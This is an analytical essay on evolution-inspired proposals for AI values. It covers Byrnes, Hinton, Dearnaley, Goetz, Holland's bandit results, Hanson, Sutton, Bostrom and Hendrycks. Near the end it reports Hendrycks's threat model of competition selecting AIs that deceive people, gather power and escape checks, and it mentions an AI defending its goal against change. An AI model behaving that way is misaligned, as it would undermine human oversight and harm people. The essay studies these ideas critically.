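An AI would need both good drives, sympathy and the desire for approval, because either alone could lead to harm. An AI with only sympathy might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. In humans, the desire for approval works against such plans because it develops into pride in being honest, following norms and respecting what other people want. An AI that cared only about approval might brainwash people into adoring it.

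Sympathy can also fail in an AI in the ways it fails in people. Seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, and helping is only one way to stop that feeling. People also look away, or come to see the sufferer as unimportant, as an enemy or as less than a person. Sympathy can also extend to things that can't suffer, so an AI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Byrnes also considered at length the worry that people behave well partly because they might get caught, whereas a machine far more powerful than anyone around it would have little to fear. He tentatively answers that pride in one's own honesty can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way. He suggests starting with an innate dislike of confusion. Someone who loves understanding things tends to admire others who share that love, and may then take pride in finding out the truth and telling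 others, even those who would rather not hear it.

These are hypotheses about a kind of AI that does not yet exist, and Byrnes reports no experiment in which copied drives made a machine kind. In *My AGI safety research* (2025) he called the approach one of "two sketchy plans", and he wrote in July 2026 that his ideas were still "very very far short" of a full plan with tests for each assumption. His main reason for optimism is that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. But no human has had the power such a machine might have, and the machine would not develop in a human body or at human speed.

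Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has suggested copying a different instinct. He wants companies to give AI "maternal instincts" so that it treats people as its babies (Fortune, 2025). He argued that a mother and her baby are "the only model" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. According to Entrepreneur, he said he did not know how to do this technically. He was still making the proposal in February 2026 (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

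This instinct would need editing as well. A baby can wake its mother at night, but she decides where it lives and what it eats. Many mammal mothers also attack anything that seems to threaten their young, which would be alarming in a machine that had to judge which people were threats to others.

### Conflict, dominance and tribes

Byrnes can leave out a drive he dislikes, but Dearnaley has less freedom to do so because his definition includes whatever adaptations people turn out to share. Commenters on his proposal listed several such adaptations that they would not want an AI to serve.

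One objection is that human values conflict every day, so they can't guide an AI. Dearnaley replies that his definition covers only the values that the great majority share. It can also include conditional values. For example, if people who grow up in dangerous times reliably care more about group cohesion, the AI should learn that rule rather than a fixed balance between cohesion and freedom.

His critic answered that politics looks more like an even split, at least over things that people can't each have separately. Two neighbours can plant different flowers, but they must live under the same tax laws. The definition therefore doesn't answer many of the questions people most need to settle. That need not be fatal, since an AI could leave such questions to voters, but evolutionary psychology doesn't imply that it should. Dearnaley also left open what to do if a few per cent of people carry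 genes that give them different values from everyone else.

The critic thought ambition and the desire for dominance would be even more dangerous in an AI than a survival instinct. Dearnaley agrees that simply copying people is unsafe. *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* describes training language models on human text as "distilling" human intelligence, and he thinks this also copies our evolved self-interest. The AI he wants would share our preferences about what happens to us. It would agree that nobody should kill a human being, but would not apply this rule to protect itself.

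That deals with the machine's ambition, but not its owner's. A desire to rule other people is also an evolved preference about outcomes. Dearnaley can reply that fairness and similar compromises evolved to keep such desires in check. But they evolved among people who could punish one another, and a dictator with an obedient, very powerful AI would have little reason to fear punishment.

Favouring one's own group raises a similar problem. The critic argued that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development, so an AI that derived our values from evolutionary psychology would probably learn tribalism. Dearnaley accepts this for life on the savanna, but he thinks that in a world of eight billion people and several nuclear-armed alliances, an intelligent person should treat the whole species as the tribe. He also thinks our habit of thinking in small groups has been maladaptive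 for thousands of years. The critic replied that technologically advanced tribes were destroying each other.

Dearnaley's reply is sensible advice, but mismatch alone does not justify it. Selection does not favour what is good for a species, as the example of the greedy predators showed. A group that drives out its neighbours and takes their land may leave more descendants, if it avoids a nuclear war. A commenter in another discussion remarked that evolutionary ethics would make Genghis Khan the most virtuous of men. If tribalism still helps groups leave more descendants in some places, mismatch gives an AI no reason to correct it there. Most of us would still want it corrected, because we care about the neighbours.

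### Guesses about the savanna

Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology consists of "plausible just-so-hypotheses". It is easier to invent a story about why social primates evolved a trait than to test it. This difficulty also limits Bostrom and Sandberg's heuristic for judging human enhancements. But Dearnaley insists that researchers can test such hypotheses by running psychological experiments, looking for the genes involved and perhaps one day simulating human evolution, though he notes that such a simulation might raise moral problems.

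He also says he needs only a clear target and a field that has begun to study it. AIs would do most of the remaining work. They would have to nearly solve evolutionary psychology, and probably neurology and psychology too. In the meantime, he expects present knowledge to be enough to establish that people do not want AI to kill everyone.

This is a fair defence against the charge that the field is immature. But the definition also makes what we value depend on how the research turns out, which is a harder problem. Suppose biologists discovered that the love of music is not an adaptation but a side effect of adaptations for speech. Dearnaley's definition, read literally, would then exclude music from human values. People would still love it, and an AI could learn that by asking them. He could let music back in through the CEV-like step, but then people's reflection would define their values,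 and biology would be one source of evidence.

### From description to "ought"

Dearnaley says that he is describing human values, not telling anyone what is right. When he writes "should", he usually means that people tend, for evolutionary reasons, to judge that one should. He also uses the word for what would raise an organism's inclusive fitness, and for what an engineer would do to keep customers happy. None of these uses crosses Hume's is-ought gap as long as they are kept separate.

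The bolder essay *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* looks for the origin of "ought" in biology, because Dearnaley finds no goals in physics and chemistry but many in psychology. Evolution explains how purposeless chemicals gave rise to creatures that pursue food and mates, and how social creatures came to expect fairness from one another. He concedes that this account loses the sense in which an "ought" has authority over us. The "ought" that remains is like an engineer's statement that we ought to use a certain beam for a bridge, which gives a reason only to people who want the bridge to stay up.

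He nevertheless concludes that "evolution is the source of ethics". This is uncontroversial as a claim about where ethics came from. But he also says that the purpose of a well-designed AI is to maximise its creators' evolutionary fitness, which makes fitness the standard for what the AI should do. An AI that took this literally might prevent people from using contraception. His proposal for value learning is more careful, since the AI would serve what people want, which he explicitly distinguishes from their fitness.

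In a forum comment that cites his essay on aligning language models, Dearnaley claimed that evolutionary ethics solves the "is–ought" problem. He argued that it explains why creatures prefer some outcomes to others and shows when their moral intuitions have stopped serving their fitness. A critic replied that Hume's problem was a different one, because explaining why we prefer something doesn't show that we are right to prefer it. Another reader accepted that evolution partly explains which "oughts" humans have, but strongly rejected the idea that any reasonable agent must therefore follow them.

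The critic is right about Hume. Dearnaley could drop the claim and lose very little, because an AI can learn what people value without settling whether they are right to value it. But he needs something like it for his conclusions about minds that did not evolve.

### Minds that did not evolve

Both the comment and the proposal deny moral weight to AIs. Dearnaley argues that morality evolved as a bargain among social animals, in which I respect your interests if you respect mine. The bargain exists because each party has its own evolutionary fitness to protect. A constructed AI has no fitness, so he considers including it in the bargain a "category error".

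He does not care whether a mind runs on carbon or silicon. He thinks a human mind uploaded to a computer would have moral weight because evolution shaped it, and so would silicon creatures that had evolved in the real world. In his view, a properly aligned AI would value its own well-being only as a means of helping us, and would refuse moral weight if we offered it. He compares such an AI to the talking cow in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which wants to be eaten and says so.

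This conclusion does not follow from a description of human intuitions. Dearnaley grants that people easily come to treat AIs as persons, and that our intuitions about AIs are unclear because our ancestors never met any. To call sympathy for an AI a mistake, he has to switch to the evolutionary sense of "should", in which doing anything that fails to serve our fitness is a mistake. Adopting a stranger's baby would often be a mistake in that sense too.

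He presents the conclusion as practical advice. If people gave rights to a very capable AI that was not fully aligned, they might hand it power it could not have seized, and he thinks this could end in human extinction. That is a strong reason to be careful about giving AIs power, but it does not show that we can do whatever we like to them, just as not letting toddlers vote doesn't make it acceptable to hurt them.

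Many people who disagree with Dearnaley think moral status depends on the capacity for experience. On this view, a being's suffering matters however the being came to exist. Carlsmith asks whether AIs could suffer and urges people to take the possibility seriously, partly because the suffering could occur on a large scale. Some philosophers hold that desires and goals might be enough for moral status even without consciousness.

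Dearnaley sets these questions aside. He writes that selection depends on how creatures respond, not on what they feel, and suggests that the concept of consciousness may be an evolved rule of thumb for recognising intelligent agents. This debunking argument would count just as much against our sense of fairness, which he wants the AI to respect.

Two computers could, by an unlikely coincidence, run identical programs, one scanned from a woman's brain and the other written from scratch by engineers. Dearnaley's account seems to give moral weight to the first program and none to the second, even though they would say the same things and, if one felt pain, the other presumably would too.

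Dearnaley thinks it would be wrong to edit the uploaded woman so that she wanted only to serve, because that would be brainwashing her into slavery. It is less clear why it would be acceptable for engineers to build a mind like that from the start. He could answer that editing would destroy wishes the woman already had, while the new mind never wanted anything else. That difference is real, but if the new mind suffered while it served, its willingness would not make the suffering harmless. To rule out such suffering, we would have to know what the mind feels.

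## Should a friendly AI leave room for better values to evolve?

Dearnaley's AI would learn the values that evolution has given people so far. Phil Goetz thinks an AI built to maximise any existing values would do great harm by stopping new ones from evolving. He thinks people's current feelings and values are only the first of many that the universe could produce, and that some of the later ones would be better. He calls this his most important objection to friendly AI.

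### A universe without fleem

Goetz made the argument in a satirical advice column for gods who create universes as a hobby. The columnist warns them about humans, an early form of life just clever enough to take control of evolution but not to understand what they are doing. Sooner or later the humans decide that all future minds must share their values. They write a function that scores every new mind and every change to an existing one, and allow only those that score well.

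A function that measured what it is like to be the new mind would slow evolution down but might not rule out the best minds. However, humans usually choose a function that measures only what a mind does, and they describe each candidate in concepts they already have. To protect their values, they permanently fix the meanings of these concepts and allow a new concept only if they can define it using the old ones. Their description of a mind may therefore omit a new kind of feeling. Even if someone noticed the feeling, it would not add to the score, because the function measures only behavior.

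Competition for high scores removes a new feeling that uses resources without raising the score. Suppose half of all minds have such a feeling and it takes up 1 per cent of their resources, so they score 1 per cent lower than the rest. If minds multiply in proportion to their scores, those with the feeling make up less than 1 per cent of the population after 460 generations.

The humans eventually fill the universe with variations on themselves. These creatures keep getting better at computing, but they rarely have complex good feelings beyond "pleasure, discovery, joy, love, and vellen", and they never feel fleem. Goetz made up the words "vellen" and "fleem", so readers can't tell what they would be missing. The columnist suggests that the gods vary the constants of physics or bombard the humans with radiation until their error-checking fails.

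Goetz later restated the argument in support of Holden Karnofsky, a charity researcher who had argued that an AI set to maximise a "friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous. One reader pointed out that Karnofsky was instead worried that programmers rarely get complicated software right the first time. Goetz thinks the goal would be dangerous even if programmers got the software right.

Goetz also doubts that human values deserve preserving. He claims that most people alive today would deny women full rights and persecute gay people, and that more information would not change their minds. Some readers replied that these attitudes often rest on religious beliefs and would not survive if those beliefs turned out to be false. Goetz adds that some people mainly want things everyone can have at once, such as physical comfort, while others mainly want to outrank their neighbours. He thinks it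 would be easier to combine our wish for comfort with the values of peaceful aliens from a distant galaxy than with our own wish to dominate.

### Better by which values?

One reader asked, "Better by which set of, ahem, values?" Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, raised a similar question by describing two futures, one with a world government that limits births and one without such a government. Values would presumably evolve differently in each, so Wei Dai asked whether Goetz considered both results equally good and, if not, how he would choose between them.

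Goetz could say that whatever evolves is better, but then he would be treating survival as the standard of good and would face the same problems as Spencer and Pernar. He could instead name another criterion, such as richer feelings, but it would come from a human mind, and a friendly AI could be designed to use it.

A commenter on the satire set out three possibilities, using the word "woogah" for whatever is supposed to be better than human values:

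- Goetz values woogah. It is then already among human values, and an AI that served them would pursue it.
- Goetz does not value woogah. He then has no reason to mind its absence.
- A universal morality makes woogah better, although nobody could ever come to see this by starting from human values. The commenter saw no evidence that any such morality exists.

This is a good reply, but the first possibility is less reassuring than it sounds. A mother can want her daughter to find work she loves without knowing what the work will be, and people can likewise want future minds to discover wonderful feelings that nobody has had yet. An AI that shared this wish would look for fleem, so Goetz would not object to its goal. But it would also have to recognise fleem, and the satire gives a reason to doubt that a scoring function written in today's concepts could do that.

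Another commenter noted that a fixed list can omit things people *already* value. Someone designing a society a few centuries ago might have built it on the seven heavenly virtues, which include chastity, patience and humility. Happiness is not one of them, so later generations who wanted more of it would have had to work against the design.

Several readers thought Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) already answered Goetz, because it is not a fixed list of values. If people would want values to keep evolving once they knew more, CEV would let them evolve. If Goetz could convince people that something was better than present human values, CEV would adopt that too. Goetz partly agreed, saying he objected less to CEV if it went "one or two levels meta", meaning it considered how values should change as well as which values people hold.

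Goetz's opponents claimed that CEV goes to whatever level of abstraction is necessary. A sceptic answered that extrapolation only means drawing consistent conclusions from what people want, which leaves open how abstract those wants should be. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI should extrapolate our wishes in the way we wish it to, which gives his defenders some support. But another reader mentioned an older objection, that people might come to accept almost anything depending on the order in which they heard the arguments. If people who heard Goetz first chose open-ended evolution, and people who heard Yudkowsky first chose to protect love and humour, there would be no single answer to what humanity would want if it knew more.

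Goetz's main reply was that anyone whose core value is the evolution of values will find it hard to improve on leaving things alone, except to keep the ecosystem from collapsing. A reader asked whether that wasn't exactly what a friendly AI should do. Someone else objected that keeping everything alive would soon bury the Earth in insects. The response was that leaving things alone means letting creatures die.

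That is the correct meaning, but it makes the policy much less attractive. An AI that left things alone would let animals starve and one group of people wipe out another, as long as the ecosystem survived. It would also have to decide what counts as a collapse. A world of algae and tapeworms might be stable, and anyone who would step in to prevent it is relying on a value other than evolution.

### Holland's slot machine

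Goetz cited John Holland's work on genetic algorithms as evidence that it is hard to do better than leaving evolution alone. Genetic algorithms are computer programs that search for solutions by imitating selection. Each program keeps a population of candidate solutions, each written as a string of 1s and 0s. It scores every string, copies strings in proportion to their scores, and then swaps segments between pairs of copies.

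Holland studied what happens to patterns within the strings. The pattern 1\*\*0, for example, covers every four-digit string that starts with 1 and ends with 0. His best-known theorem gives a minimum for the share of the population that a pattern can expect to have in the next generation:

*p*′ ≥ *p* × (*u* / *ū*) × (1 − *ε*)

Here *p* is the pattern's present share, *u* is the average score of the strings that contain it, *ū* is the average score of the whole population, and *ε* is the largest chance that swapping or mutation breaks the pattern up. If a pattern is found in 10 per cent of strings, those strings score 20 per cent above average, and the pattern breaks up one time in twenty, it has an expected share of at least 10 × 1.2 × 0.95 = 11.4 per cent.

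*Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Holland, 1992; first edition 1975) uses a slot machine with two arms to examine whether it is wise to give successful patterns a growing share. One arm pays better on average, but the player doesn't know which. Every coin spent on the worse arm is partly wasted, yet a player who tests the arms too little may settle on the wrong one.

Let arm A pay out one coin 60 per cent of the time and arm B 40 per cent of the time, and give the player 1,000 coins. Someone who knew which arm was better would play only A and expect 600 coins back. A player who doesn't know could test each arm equally often and then put all the remaining coins into the arm that had paid more. The expected loss depends on how long the tests last:

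| Trials of each arm before choosing | Chance of choosing the worse arm | Expected loss compared with always playing A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 38 coins |
| 50 | 2% | 14 coins |
| 100 | 0.2% | 20 coins |
| 500 | no coins left to choose with | 100 coins |

About 50 trials of each arm is best. With a million coins, the best number rises only to about 200, so nearly all the extra coins go to the arm that looks better. Holland concluded that the better-looking arm should receive exponentially more trials than the other as the total grows. A genetic algorithm similarly gives above-average patterns a larger share each generation, and Holland argued that this made it close to optimal.

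Rudolph's *Reflections on Bandit Problems and Selection Methods in Uncertain Environments* later showed that the player can lose less by replacing the fixed number of tests with a rule that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In the example with 1,000 coins, the player could stop when one arm was six wins ahead. This takes about 30 trials of each arm on average and reduces the expected loss from 14 coins to about 7. Rudolph proved that the improvement approaches a factor of four as the number of coins grows, and called Holland's claim of minimal losses "untenable".

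Macready and Wolpert (1998), in *Bandit problems and the exploration/exploitation tradeoff*, analysed a slot machine whose payoffs follow a bell curve. They worked out the best strategy for a player with one or two pulls and compared it with one based on a genetic algorithm. This corrected an earlier error about the "supposed optimality" of genetic algorithms for this problem.

Some of the best strategies involve no evolution. One is to calculate the highest average payoff each arm could plausibly have, given its results so far, and play the arm with the highest figure. Lai proved in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* that rules of this kind become optimal as the number of trials grows. Another strategy, Thompson sampling, chooses each arm with a probability equal to the player's current estimate of the chance that it is the best. Zeevi (2025) describes it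 as one of the most widely used and studied methods for such problems.

Holland also believed that genetic algorithms efficiently combine good short patterns into better long ones. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) accepts that the algorithms have solved real problems, but argues that none of Holland's theorems fully supports his explanation of why they work.

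Goetz had been fairly careful about what Holland proved. He said he was relying on three whole chapters, in which Holland used "optimal" in a special sense and did not compare evolution with other kinds of search. Rudolph's results help Goetz a little. A population of two does very badly at the slot machine because it has no memory of earlier trials, but a population of the right size, in which individuals compete only with their neighbours, behaves much like Rudolph's improved player. Selection may therefore be a good way to allocate trials. But Goetz needed to show that an intelligent designer could hardly improve on selection, and the theorems don't show that.

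### What counts as a payoff?

All these results assume that somebody has already decided what counts as a payoff, such as coins from a slot machine. In *Searching Nonlinear Functions for High Values*, Holland (1989) assumes that each state of a system has "some worth", such as money in an economy or fitness in genetics, and deliberately sets aside the problem of how to assign it.

If the arms are rival values, the payoff in nature is offspring. Suppose one community values music and long friendships and averages 1.8 children per couple, while another values obedience and averages 2.4. Selection will give more and more trials to obedience. If the payoff were happiness instead, the same mathematics might favour music and friendship. Holland's theorem applies equally well to both payoffs and gives no reason to prefer either.

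A designer who chose happiness as the payoff would be fixing the standard for judging all later values, which is the mistake the humans make in Goetz's satire. If she chose offspring instead, she would get whichever values spread best. Goetz wants a process that discovers new standards of what is good, and he can't learn whether evolution does that from a theorem about scoring well on a given standard.

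The slot machine is a poor model of values in two other ways. Its arms pay at fixed rates, but when people's values change, so does what they count as a payoff. Children raised to prize obedience may think the world improved when the musicians died out. Trying out a society that enjoys cruelty would also harm people, whereas a bad trial costs the gambler only a coin.

Holland's later paper suits Goetz better in one respect, because it describes ecologies and economies as systems that never settle down. They find solutions that are "adequate, not optimal", and there is always room for improvement. Someone who hopes for endless novelty could welcome this.

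### Letting values mature

Soares shares much of Goetz's hope. He expects the best future to look unrecognisably alien. He wants descendants whose goals would baffle him, as children's goals have always baffled their parents. "I want our values to be able to mature!" he writes. But like Yudkowsky, he thinks this will happen only if the first very powerful AI starts from human values, because we can judge new values only by what we already care about or would care about on reflection.

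Soares thinks the wish to welcome very different minds is itself a human value. He imagines intelligent ants that would happily murder us and lay eggs in our corpses, but refrain only because we are well defended. He expects our descendants would be fond of them anyway.

We can be fond of the ants without approving of everything they do. If they were about to exterminate a gentler species that had not yet developed advanced technology, Soares would want humans to bargain for the victims' lives. Someone with no preference between outcomes would see no reason to bargain.

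Soares also considers a future in which humanity never builds a superintelligent AI and is never conquered by aliens. He very roughly estimates that this future has about a four in five chance of turning out at least as well as a universe full of flourishing human civilisations. The estimate depends heavily on people remaining free to leave a failing society and try another way of living. If they could not leave, he thinks civilisation could easily get stuck in a bad state.

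Letting people move freely between societies would allow a kind of evolution, since societies vary and some outlast others. But people would choose where to live based on what they cared about, so a society could grow by being pleasant to live in as well as through births. A designer who wanted new values to appear could protect this freedom without treating survival as the measure of success. She would still have to worry about people who could not leave, such as children, and about societies that made their members stop wanting to leave.

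### The danger of drift

Dearnaley worries that values will change too easily. A very capable AI would influence what people want through persuasion, and later through drugs and genetic engineering. He compares an AI whose goal is to give people whatever they want to a self-driving car that steers by a weathervane attached to its own bonnet. Such an AI might also learn that it could make its job easier by getting people to want things that are simple to supply.

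People might approve of every change in their values and still reach a terrible outcome. If each generation kept 95 per cent of the values it inherited and replaced the rest, 36 per cent of the original values would remain after 20 generations and less than 1 per cent after 100. Dearnaley puts the chance that human values will mutate beyond recognition at roughly 50 per cent, even if we build an AI that does what people want.

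He doesn't want to freeze today's values either. People have hardly begun to think about questions such as how to treat minds uploaded to computers, and they still hold prejudices that their descendants will probably regret. A powerful AI would also defend its final goal against anyone who tried to change it, so the generation that set the goal would have a permanent veto over all later ones.

Dearnaley considers several ways to avoid both dangers. The AI could follow the values people would have had without its influence, but it would affect so much of their lives that he doubts anyone could work out those values. It could average human values over a long period, but this would only slow the drift. It could stay close to the average values of everyone who has ever lived, but only about one in fourteen of those people is alive today, and most of the others lived before modern science.

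He tentatively prefers a compromise in which the AI would serve people's current values and use their evolved instincts to break ties. If genetic engineers changed what people wanted, the AI would take the new wants into account only if the altered humans could survive with Stone Age tools at least as well as an evolved species.

He tests the rule on psychopaths, who make up perhaps 2 to 4 per cent of the population, and assumes for the sake of argument that their condition is mostly genetic. Engineers might remove the genes responsible, but in a Stone Age world psychopaths could evolve again and prosper by exploiting everyone else. Under the rule, the AI would therefore have to keep considering what psychopaths would have wanted, even after none were left. A different edit would pass the test. People now find it easy to think of their enemies as less than human, which makes killing them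 easier. Engineers could restrict this ability so that it worked only against groups that had dehumanised others first. The altered people would be more peaceful but could still defend themselves, so the AI would accept their new values.

Dearnaley's rule would limit drift, but it has little to do with whether a change is good. If people who had lost all taste for cruelty were slightly less fit for life with stone tools, the AI would discount their kindness. Dearnaley uses fitness only to set a boundary and lets people's wishes decide everything inside it, but he still needs to explain why being less fit for that life should make a kinder person's values count for less.

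One of his readers would freeze people's final values immediately and let only their beliefs about how to achieve them change. A man who wants all humans to flourish, but thinks that one race is less than human, may drop that belief once he gets to know some of its members. He would then treat them very differently, though his final value would be the same.

Dearnaley replies that people often can't say which of their values are final. Goetz goes further and argues that the brain stores values in networks with no top or bottom, so none of them are final. If he is right, there is no separate set of final values for an AI to hold fixed. Designers could still give special protection to a few things that matter most, and Dearnaley asks whether our descendants would always agree to keep some abstract features of human life.

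He would also worry less if people were spreading to many stars and their values were diverging, because anything he would mourn might then survive somewhere. Goetz's columnist similarly advises gods to place life in clusters of stars too far apart for one species to take over everything. Dearnaley doubts that distance will protect us, since he expects people to change themselves much faster than they can settle other stars.

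Not everyone would accept such variety, either. A reader of Goetz's restatement pointed out that someone who cares above all about preventing torture should not be content with giving torturers a region of their own. An AI that left room for many kinds of values would have to forbid some of them, and its designers would have to use their current values to decide which.

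## Would competition among AI systems preserve anything of value?

Goetz wants a friendly AI to leave evolution room to produce new values. The economist Robin Hanson suggests, more specifically, letting market competition shape the values of AI systems. He came to this idea through a worry about human culture.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson attributes human success to our ability to copy one another's behaviour. In the past, societies with harmful customs tended to die out, and better customs spread. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by a sympathetic interviewer, quotes his explanation of why this process no longer works.

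Cultural evolution needs many different cultures, and enough of the bad ones have to fail. Hanson thinks both conditions have weakened. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture that elites share worldwide. Peace, health and wealth now keep almost every culture alive, whatever its customs. Meanwhile, the world economy doubles in under twenty years, and activists change customs for reasons mostly unrelated to whether those customs help a society last. Hanson calls the result cultural drift, and considers falling birth rates its clearest symptom.

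He does not think business methods have this problem. A firm can try a new accounting system by itself, and may go bankrupt if the system is bad enough, but a couple can't change the age at which their society expects people to marry.

Hanson predicts that population will fall, that innovation will stop in roughly 50 to 100 years, and that the descendants of insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, will eventually build a new civilisation. His interviewer thinks the prediction about innovation is the weakest. It relies on economic models whose author says they are not forecasts, and universities may let a smaller population keep innovating.

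In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson is a little more hopeful. Most people don't want profit to govern marriage or schooling, but they seem more willing to let it govern AI. If firms ran AIs with many different norms and copied the profitable ones, markets could supply both the variety and the selection that human culture has lost.

Hanson thinks two attitudes could prevent this. People who love AIs too much might give them rights that protect them from the market. People who fear AIs too much might pass laws forcing them to follow human culture, which would stop better adapted AI cultures from evolving. He therefore sees forced alignment as one of the obstacles, although most writers on friendly AI regard it as the goal.

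### Adaptive for whom?

One of Hanson's readers objected that he uses "adaptive" in several senses. A culture can be adaptive because it spreads, because it helps its human members have children, or because it makes an AI profitable enough for its owner to run more copies. These senses can conflict, since an AI that sold people endless entertainment might be very profitable but leave its customers with fewer children. The reader added that the most obvious adaptation for an AI culture would be to stop including humans.

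In the discussion that followed, someone objected that the reader had confused capitalism with general prosperity in claiming that capitalism lowers birth rates. This objection may be a fair defence of capitalism, but it doesn't show that AI cultures selected for profit would be good for people.

Another reader compared selection to a river cutting a canyon, whose shape nothing was aiming at. AIs would also change the markets that selected them, so they would have no fixed standard to adapt to. Hanson partly answers this by also proposing to steer human culture deliberately, with governments that pursue targets such as an early date for a million people living in space. This supplies an aim, but people would have to choose it, and they could just as well choose one unrelated to adaptation.

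*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view drift is a problem. If the Amish replace modern liberal societies, selection between cultures is working as it should. Hanson says he wants people to look at culture from the outside, but the losses he mentions, such as liberal norms and centuries of innovation, matter mainly to people inside his own culture. The same question arises for AI. Even if markets produced AI cultures that lasted for a million years, we would still have to ask whether those cultures contained anything Hanson would value.

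### Those who welcome successors

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks people should be glad to hand the world on. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-step argument that AIs or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us:

1. No government or organisation represents humanity with a single view of how to run the world.
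2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton considers the shift from replication to design the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. Living things are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. People can have intelligent children, for example, without knowing how intelligence works. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it faster and in more ways.

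This makes Sutton an unusual ally for anyone who wants natural selection to continue. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that in a talk that month he called AI the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe. But he told Patel that future AIs may design one another rather than replicate, and he welcomes this end to evolution by replication.

Patel accepted all four steps but did not find them reassuring. Sutton had said we could choose to see AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and we would not happily hand power to a future generation of them. He also said that a Russian fed up with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks had in mind. Parents don't plan their children's whole lives, but they try to raise them to be honest, and Patel thought we could do the same for AI.

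Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach. He warned against feeling entitled to control the future, but agreed that change should be voluntary. That is a large concession, because nothing in his four steps makes voluntary change likely. If the most intelligent gain power regardless of what anyone else wants, people who do not volunteer will need some protection. Sutton favours "decentralized cooperation", in which agents with different goals work together for mutual benefit, and BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he opposes regulation driven by fear. Like the compassion Pernar hoped for, such cooperation need not extend to people who have nothing to offer.

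The effective accelerationists, an online movement that began in 2022, reach a similar conclusion from physics. Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos", and his co-founders argued that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy. They regard life, markets and AI as products of this tendency and want to speed it up. In their founding notes, they disclaim any special loyalty to biological life. Even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen and doesn't show that the result is worth promoting. For example, a wildfire releases a forest's energy much faster than the trees did, but that is not a reason to start one.

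Others who accept succession are more selective. Dan Faggella, who runs the firm Emerj AI Research, talks about a "worthy successor". In a January 2026 conversation with the writer Robert Wright, he discussed the traits such a successor would need and which kinds of succession to avoid. Someone who takes this view judges successors by something other than their ability to win, so they need a reason to expect that the winners will have the right traits.

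### All work and no play

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition among AI systems might not preserve anything of value. He imagined digital minds that could copy themselves and compete for work. Many activities that people enjoy, such as music, dancing and joking, may have evolved partly because they showed others how healthy or clever someone was. If digital minds had a more efficient way to prove their abilities, these activities would take time and earn nothing. Minds that did nothing but work would then make more copies of themselves than minds that kept these activities.

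Suppose minds that only work start as 1 per cent of the population and grow by 3 per cent a year, while minds that also make music start as 99 per cent and grow by 2 per cent. The ratio of workers to musicians then rises by about 0.98 per cent a year. The two groups are equal after about 470 years, and workers make up 99 per cent of the population after about 940. If the workers doubled every year instead, as software easily could, they would reach 99 per cent in less than 14 years.

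The musicians in this example survive, and over 940 years of 2 per cent growth their numbers increase more than a hundred million times. Someone who cares about the total amount of music rather than the share of minds that make it might be delighted. But the number of musicians would fall if growth stopped because both groups needed the same limited energy or computers. If the total stayed fixed while the shares changed in the same way, about 1 musician would remain for every 99 at the start.

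The calculation also assumes that every copy of a worker stays a worker. If just 1 per cent of workers took up music each year, the workers' share of the population would never grow, because imperfect inheritance (the last term of the Price equation) would cancel their advantage. So Bostrom's scenario requires minds that copy their habits very reliably. Digital minds might do so, since copying software introduces few errors and their owners could correct them.

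Bostrom also described a worse possibility, in which minds replace their parts with more efficient ones until no conscious minds remain. The economy could keep growing with nobody there to enjoy it. Readers debated this on a mailing list in October 2004. One argued that removing conscious experience would bring no advantage, since blind people are not fitter than sighted ones. Another replied that our kind of experience comes from a poor ability to examine our own minds, so minds that could examine themselves fully would have an advantage. We do not know whether consciousness puts a mind at a disadvantage, so we cannot tell whether competition would remove it.

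Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making authority at the top. It could, for example, tax the workers until making music was as profitable as working. A singleton is close to the central control that Sutton opposes, and people would have good reason to fear whoever ran it. Binding agreements between many powers might achieve the same result, but each would need to know that the others were not secretly copying workers.

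### Selection for selfish machines

Hanson's market could also produce AIs that are dangerous to people, as Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety concludes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He claims that competition between companies and between countries will make natural selection a dominant force in AI development, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

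Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has and a few more, so it will generally do better. The first company can then relax its rule or lose business. Companies will also check their AIs less often to save money, since the checks may find nothing wrong for months. On this account, AIs that deceive people and gather power can spread without any company wanting them to.

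Hendrycks calls an AI "selfish" if its behaviour spreads it, or others like it, at the expense of everyone else, whether or not it has selfish feelings. Generations of AI could pass in minutes, so selection might produce such behaviour much faster than it does in animals.

Animals also evolved to help one another, but Hendrycks doubts that the same causes would protect us. Animals return favours when they expect to need each other again, but an advanced AI might need nothing from humans. Animals also help relatives who share their genes, but AIs would share far more information with one another than with us. Competition between groups can favour loyalty, but that loyalty would be to other AIs. In his lecture slides, Hendrycks cites factory farming as an example of what happens to creatures outside the cooperating group.

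He does not think the outcome is certain. The strength of selection depends on how much AIs vary and how fiercely their owners compete. He therefore recommends institutions that encourage cooperation, along with more careful design of AIs' goals.

### Breeding instead of going feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but so does dog breeding. Wolves became dogs that obey people because people killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding. If selection by people can produce obedience, AIs will not necessarily be selfish just because they undergo selection.

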